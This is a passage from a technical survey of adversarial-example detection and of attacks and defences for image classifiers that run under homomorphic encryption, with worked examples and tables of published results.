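The search always succeeds because x is within 4 steps of the attacked image. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from x, so the detector's label for it must be correct. The search is difficult because there are so many images to check. Each colour value has up to nine options, so a thumbnail with 3,072 colour values has as many as 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, possible neighbours.

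The construction needs no extra training data, only computing time. Tramèr points out that researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust with extra computing time, and that the main obstacle appears to be a shortage of training data. If a detector's very high score is correct, it therefore implies a breakthrough in robust classification.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 detectors, and the published results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One of the 12 was the detector by Lee and colleagues that Osakabe and colleagues used for comparison. Its results implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% at ε = 10/255, when the best known classifier had 59%. Tramèr says the main reason for such results is that most of the designers tested only fixed attacks.

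The same calculation applies to Osakabe and colleagues' detector. Tramèr adds the false alarm rate, the missed attack rate and the plain classifier's error rate. Under PGD at 8/255, the first two total 0.2% and the third is 4.8%, so the system would handle at least 95% of images correctly. If PGD were the worst possible attack, this would imply that a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without extra data had about 79%. The FGSM results already show that PGD was not the worst attack for this detector.

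Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 gives a slow detector that is reliable up to ε. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compares a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for perturbations up to 4/255 and a detector with a guarantee of 37% for perturbations up to 8/255.

A secret key could partly get around the theorem, which is about whether harmful perturbations exist, not how hard they are to find. A keyed detector that misses many perturbations might still be useful if attackers couldn't find them without the key. The theorem does apply to any claim that a detector remains reliable against every perturbation after its key leaks.

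### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence. The defender publishes a model but keeps some private information, which could include a key. The attacker studies the model and submits inputs. In defence by detection, the defender must raise an alarm whenever the published model gets too many of these inputs wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may compute new answers, and must either get them right or raise an alarm.

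For classification, they prove that anyone who can build a detection defence can build a mitigation defence, and vice versa. The defender turns detection into mitigation by returning the published model's answer together with the detector's alarm. The defender turns mitigation into detection by computing the protected answer and raising an alarm if it differs from the published model's. Unlike Tramèr's construction, both conversions are fast, and neither requires a limit on the size of the perturbation.

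Osakabe and colleagues essentially raise an alarm when two answers differ. This works in the proof because an image has only one correct label, so two correct answers must agree. But the proof assumes that the protected classifier either answers correctly under attack or raises its own alarm. A detector based on disagreement therefore needs a robust classifier, and the bypass attack showed that block shuffling doesn't provide one when the attacker has the weights.

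The equivalence fails for systems that generate text or images, where two different answers can both be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, if certain cryptographic tools are secure.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

In most of these experiments, half the test images were attacked. Attacks are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a bigger problem.

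Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, 100 of them attacked, and uses the detector of Osakabe and colleagues, which was 93.9% accurate on CW. They don't report separate figures for clean and attacked images, so assume 93.9% for both. The detector would catch about 94 of the attacked images, but it would also flag 6.1% of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 6,094 images, so only about one in 66 flagged images would be an attacked one.

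The table repeats the calculation for other results. For Wang and colleagues, the false alarm rates follow from the accuracy figures they report.

| Detector and test | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osakabe and colleagues, CW | 6.1% | 94 | 6,094 |
| Osakabe and colleagues, PGD | 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, MNIST, trained on PGD and tested on FGSM | 0.14% | 100 | 140 |
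| Wang and colleagues, trained on one collection of faces and tested on another | 9.3% | 100 | about 9,250 |

Even at 99.9% accuracy, half the alarms are false. The last row shows the worst result from the tests that switched between collections of faces. The detector caught every attacked image, but it also flagged nearly one in ten clean photographs because they came from a less familiar source. With the two collections swapped, it made no mistakes. A service can't easily predict its false alarm rate from a published test, since its users' pictures will differ from the test's.

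The harm from false alarms depends on how the service handles flagged images. If staff check every one, they must look at almost 6,200 images to find 94 attacks. If the service rejects them automatically, it turns away about one legitimate user in 16. An authentication tag avoids these false alarms when detecting changes made in transit.

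## Classifying encrypted images without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption lets a server classify an image without decrypting it. *Encrypt What Matters* (2026) lists medical images, identity documents and personal photographs as images a customer might want classified this way. Only the customer can decrypt the image or the result, so the server can't inspect the image for signs of an adversarial perturbation.

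### How the server computes on ciphertext

The process has five steps:

1. The customer creates a secret key and a set of evaluation keys, which allow calculation but not decryption. The server gets only the evaluation keys.
2. The customer encrypts the pixel values and sends them to the server.
3. The server runs its network on the ciphertext, usually with unencrypted weights.
4. The server returns an encrypted score for each class.
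5. The customer decrypts the scores and picks the class with the highest one.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scheme for this, CKKS, named after its inventors' initials. In a toy version, suppose the secret key is 321 and every calculation keeps only the last five digits of the result. To encrypt a red value of 118, the customer multiplies it by 100 and adds a small random error, say 3, which gives 11,803. The customer then picks a random number, say 456, and subtracts 456 × 321, which gives 65,427. The ciphertext is the pair (65,427, 456). To decrypt it, the customer adds 456 × 321 back, which gives 11,803, and divides by 100 to get 118.03.

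The server can double the hidden value by doubling both numbers in the pair. The new pair, (30,854, 912), decrypts to 236.06. The real scheme uses polynomials with thousands of coefficients instead of single numbers, but multiplication by a known weight works the same way.

A network also needs activation functions, the non-linear steps between its layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. CKKS can only add, multiply and rearrange numbers, so designers replace ReLU with a polynomial, such as x². For the same reason, the networks in *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) average neighbouring values where an ordinary network might take the largest. Some other schemes can apply any function with a lookup table, but they work only on whole numbers, so the network has to round its values.

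These substitutions can lower accuracy. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) found that transformers kept more of their accuracy with polynomial activations than convolutional networks did, and that convolutional networks lost more on harder tasks.

### What happens to a perturbed image

Kern and colleagues write the output of the encrypted network as:

f_CKKS(x) = f(x) + e_π(x) + e_CKKS(x)

Here f(x) is the ordinary network's output, e_π is the error from using polynomials, and e_CKKS is the random error from encryption. For a perturbed image, x + δ replaces x throughout. If both errors are small, the encrypted network makes the same mistake as the ordinary one.

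Modifying the network to use polynomials and rounding may change which perturbations work. But the modified network would give almost the same answers on unencrypted images, so any extra robustness would come from the modifications, not the encryption.

The polynomials also give an attacker a new way to make the classifier fail. A polynomial follows the activation function only over a limited range. For example, (v + 1)²/4 roughly follows ReLU between −1 and 1, but at 10 it gives 30.25 instead of 10. Applying the same polynomial twice more gives 244 and then about 15,000. Values that grow this way can soon become too large for the ciphertext to hold, and decryption then gives a meaningless result.

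Kern and colleagues used PGD to search for images that cause such overflows, allowing rotations of up to 17° and colour changes of up to 15/255. They succeeded with 46.7% of the test images on the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.1% on the smaller one.

An honest customer would probably notice a nonsensical answer, but it would be a poor sign of an attack, because unaltered images can also cause overflows and a perturbation can change the label without causing one. In the same study, 5.18% of unaltered digits from a second collection overflowed a network designed around MNIST. Kern and colleagues prevent overflows by calculating in advance how large each value in the network can get, then fitting the polynomials to that range. This lowered accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 network from 77.28% to 75.13%.

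### Changing an encrypted image without seeing it

Homomorphic ciphertexts are malleable by design, because the server has to change them in order to calculate. *PRICE* (2026), a system for classifying phone images in the cloud, lists the addition of an unencrypted number to a ciphertext among its basic operations. If the number is a perturbation, the result is:

Dec(Enc(x) + δ) ≈ x + δ

In the toy example, adding 800 to the first number of the pair gives (66,227, 456), which decrypts to 126.03. Someone can therefore raise the red value by 8 without knowing the key or the original value.

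An attacker who hasn't seen the image therefore has more control than in counter mode, and can choose the sign of each change as well as its size. The attacker still can't compute the gradient for that image, but could add a universal perturbation, which works on many images.

An authentication tag on the ciphertext would reveal changes made on the way to the server, but it can't restrict what the server does afterwards. *Cerium* (2025), a system for running large encrypted models, states that homomorphic encryption provides confidentiality but doesn't by itself guarantee a correct calculation, and it leaves malicious servers out of its threat model. A server that wanted to mislead a customer wouldn't need a perturbation, since it could return a different answer.

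Perturbations could be more useful to a server that wants to know what the picture shows. Moran and Juvekar (2019), in *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures*, studied an attacker who can add patterns to a secret image and learns only whether the predicted class changes. The attacker doesn't know what the class is before or after the change. The attack has three steps:

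1. The attacker chooses 100 random patterns, N₁ to N₁₀₀.
2. For each pattern, the attacker finds the smallest multiple mᵢ that changes the network's answer, so that M(X + mᵢNᵢ) ≠ M(X), where X is the secret image and M(X) is its predicted class.
3. The attacker gives the 100 multiples to a second network, which has learned from known images to turn such lists back into pictures.

On MNIST, the reconstructed pictures showed the right digit and often its slant, stroke width and curvature. Moran and Juvekar call the results preliminary and give sample pictures but no error rate.

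The attack gets its information from what the customer does after decrypting the answer, such as opening a door or not, so it doesn't need to break the encryption. This limits the attack, because finding each multiple takes several attempts, and the customer has to decrypt and react to an answer each time. With ten attempts per pattern, that would be 1,000 answers about one picture.

### Attacks by the customer

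A customer who wants to fool the classifier can perturb the image before encrypting it. The protocol allows this because it accepts any properly encrypted image. The server can't limit the size of the perturbation, and without an extra proof from the customer it can't check that the colour values lie between 0 and 255.

Xue, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data*, tested such attacks on small networks with square activations and rounded values. The attacker is a customer who sends encrypted images and decrypts the score for each class, but has no access to the weights. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of retinal photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

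They compared Square with SimBA-DCT, a query attack that adds or subtracts one wave-like pattern at a time and keeps the changes that lower the correct class's score. Their version starts with the coarsest patterns and makes larger changes to them than to the fine ones. The table gives success rates, first for attacks that accept any wrong label and then for attacks that seek a particular one.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, any label | CIFAR-10, chosen label | Retinas, any label | Retinas, chosen label |
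|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 85.64% | 71.56% | 64.32% | 64.14% |
| SimBA-DCT | 78.28% | 73.98% | 73.28% | 51.49% |
| Xue and colleagues' attack | 94.38% | 94.22% | 89.92% | 76.48% |

On CIFAR-10, the best attack needed an average of about 100 queries to produce any wrong label and 200 to produce a chosen one. But the perturbations were large. Those aimed at any wrong label had an average L2 norm of 3.61, while researchers often use a budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 3.61 is equivalent to changing every value by about 17/255. The results show that encrypted networks are easy to fool with changes of this size, but not how well they would resist changes of 8/255.

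The study is less clear about whether encrypted networks are more robust than ordinary ones. Xue and colleagues report that SimBA-DCT's success rate for chosen labels was about 80% lower on an encrypted network than on an ordinary one. That comparison can't be for the same conditions as the table, which gives a success rate of 73.98% on the encrypted network, because the rate on the ordinary network would then have to exceed 100%.

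*RobPI*, a 2026 paper from the same group, suggests the opposite, that encrypted services make a malicious customer's task easier. Its evidence is that the group's attack needs fewer queries than older attacks, but this doesn't compare encrypted networks with ordinary ones. The attack results in its main table are identical to those in the 2022 paper, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

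Encryption slows the attacker. Xue and colleagues write that an encrypted query takes about a thousand times as long as an ordinary one. If an ordinary query takes a hundredth of a second, 200 encrypted queries would take about 33 minutes.

### Adding noise to the scores

As a defence, both papers propose that the server add random noise to the encrypted scores before returning them. The server can do this without decrypting anything, because the scores are as malleable as the image. The noise is meant to mislead an attacker who compares the scores from two queries to see whether a change has helped.

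Suppose the true difference between the two scores is A, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The noise reverses the comparison with probability:

P = ½ − ½ erf(|A| / 2σ)

Here erf is the error function from statistics. With the papers' setting of σ = 0.1 and a difference of 0.05, the attacker draws the wrong conclusion about 36% of the time. The same formula gives the chance that noise swaps the top two classes for a clean image, which is about 1 in 5,000 queries if their scores are 0.5 apart. The noise can therefore disrupt the attacker's search without changing many answers.

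The next table gives *RobPI*'s CIFAR-10 results, with its reported failure rates converted to success rates. The attacker had about 200 queries per image to produce any wrong label and 300 to produce a chosen one.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, any label | Attack success, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the image | 72.86% | 97.97% | 60.78% |
| Adversarial training | 67.88% | 50.92% | 13.80% |
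| Noise added to the scores | 74.10% | 43.83% | 11.96% |
| Noise added to the scores, with noisy training | 74.55% | 36.64% | 8.12% |

Adding noise to the image helped least, which both papers attribute to the square activations. Squaring 0.1 gives 0.01, so small values nearly disappear after a few layers. Adversarial training came close to the scores achieved with noise but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by several points. The adversarial training was mild, with perturbed images making up only 10% of the training data.

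Even with the best defence, more than a third of untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, succeeded. The noise also doesn't fix the network's weaknesses. An attacker who computed a perturbation on a substitute model wouldn't need the scores, and neither paper reports a transfer attack of this kind.

*RobPI* tests an attacker who sends each image several times and averages the scores. With three repetitions, the attacker's success rate at forcing a chosen label rose from 8.12% to 16.48%. With five, it fell back to 8.02%, because the total number of queries stayed at 300 and the attacker could try only 60 changes. An attacker with more queries could repeat each image five times without trying fewer changes.

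To counter averaging, *RobPI* proposes noise with an average of 3 instead of 0, and reports that the attack's success rate fell from 16.48% to 9.26%. This drop is hard to explain if the server adds the same average amount to every score, because that amount cancels out when the attacker subtracts one score from another. Noise added one layer earlier should be harder to average away, but it reduced the success rate only to 14.23% and lowered clean accuracy to 70.83%.

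### Stealing a model through encrypted queries

A customer could also use encrypted queries to build the substitute model for a transfer attack. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues tried this in *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples* on a digit classifier that returns only a label. The classifier is an existing example application for Concrete ML, a public toolkit for homomorphic inference.

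The attacker starts with 1,000 labelled MNIST digits and makes altered copies by brightening the pixels that form each digit. The attacker then encrypts the copies, collects the service's labels for them and trains a new network on all the images. After 4,000 queries, the new network was 88% accurate, compared with 96% for the service's network, which had learned from 50,000 images.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also retrained the original network on brightened digits with their correct labels, a simple form of adversarial training. This didn't prevent the theft, since a copy of the retrained network still reached 89% after 3,000 queries.

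It is unclear how much the attacker learned from the service, because the study doesn't report the accuracy of a network trained on the 1,000 labelled digits alone, and a brightened 7 usually still gets the label 7, which the attacker already knew. The brightening is also much simpler than a PGD perturbation. Still, the experiment shows that someone can send thousands of near-identical images to an encrypted service without the server being able to detect that they are alike.

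### Detectors whose results the server can't read

An ordinary service might notice such a series by comparing each new image with earlier ones. Chaturvedi and colleagues consider several kinds of detector, including this one and one that compares the outputs of two classifiers, as Osakabe and colleagues' detector does. They find that the server could run any of them on an encrypted image, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the customer, who may be the attacker, could decrypt it.

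The server could still use the detector's result without decrypting it. If the detector outputs d = 1 for a suspicious image and d = 0 for a normal one, the server could multiply every score by 1 − d, so that the customer receives only zeros for a suspicious image. But the server's operator couldn't tell that an answer had been refused, and so couldn't block the account. The customer would see the zeros and could keep adjusting the image until they disappeared. Running a second network under encryption would also require more computation.

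Chaturvedi and colleagues object to any defence that lets the server alter its answers, which would include the noise in *RobPI*. They argue that a malicious server could use this freedom to send altered answers to honest customers and work out their secret keys from how they react.

Gluch and colleagues prove that encryption can make detection impossible for some artificial tasks. In one of them, each natural input consists of a public key, a bit and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a classifier can read the unencrypted one. An attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one. Without the secret key, no practical classifier can do noticeably better than guessing on these inputs, and no practical detector can distinguish them from natural inputs. Ordinary photographs don't have labels that depend on a hidden bit, so this is not a practical attack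 on image classifiers.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a detector for adversarial perturbations under homomorphic encryption. Recent systems are mostly designed for speed and privacy. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), for example, assumes a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn about the customer's data. It isn't designed to protect the model.

The closest work makes the classifier itself more robust. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) describes a homomorphic version of randomized smoothing by Jovanovic and colleagues. In randomized smoothing, the server adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, one can prove that no perturbation smaller than a certain size will change it. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add this noise without decrypting the image, just as it lets an attacker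 add a perturbation. However, the server has to run the slow encrypted network once for every copy.

*Encrypt What Matters* studies an approach that requires less computation, in which the customer encrypts only the private part of a picture, such as a face. The server could screen the rest for perturbations, but a malicious customer could put them in the encrypted part.

### Inputs that require a shared key

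Another approach limits who can submit an image. *Encrypted-Input Program Obfuscation* (Crescenzo, Bahler and McIntosh, 2020) starts from program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that reading its code reveals no more than running it. Obfuscation alone doesn't protect a classifier, because an attacker who can run it freely can still carry out a query attack.

Their version adds a secret key, and the program works only on inputs encrypted with it. The program's owner shares the key with the devices that supply those inputs. They suggest using this for sensors that send encrypted data to a program in the cloud. A cloud employee who copied the program couldn't read its workings or test images on it, which would rule out both PGD and query attacks. With homomorphic encryption, by contrast, any customer can create a key and submit valid images.

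One of their constructions uses garbled circuits, which replace each 0 and 1 in a calculation with a random-looking label. Someone with the program but not the key doesn't know which labels represent a given image. This technique can hide any calculation of practical size, and they found much faster methods for simpler programs such as decision trees.

Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to images in *Encrypted-Input Obfuscation of Image Classifiers*. They prove their classifier secure against people who read its code and people who try to query it, assuming that ordinary secret-key encryption is secure. They describe its accuracy as much better than guessing and not much worse than k-nearest neighbours, an old method that labels a picture by the most similar training images. A modern neural network would be far more accurate on most photographs.

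The protection depends on who has the key. A malicious key holder can encrypt a perturbed image, and the program will classify it like any other. If that person also sees the program's outputs, they can run a query attack, as a customer of a homomorphic encryption service can.
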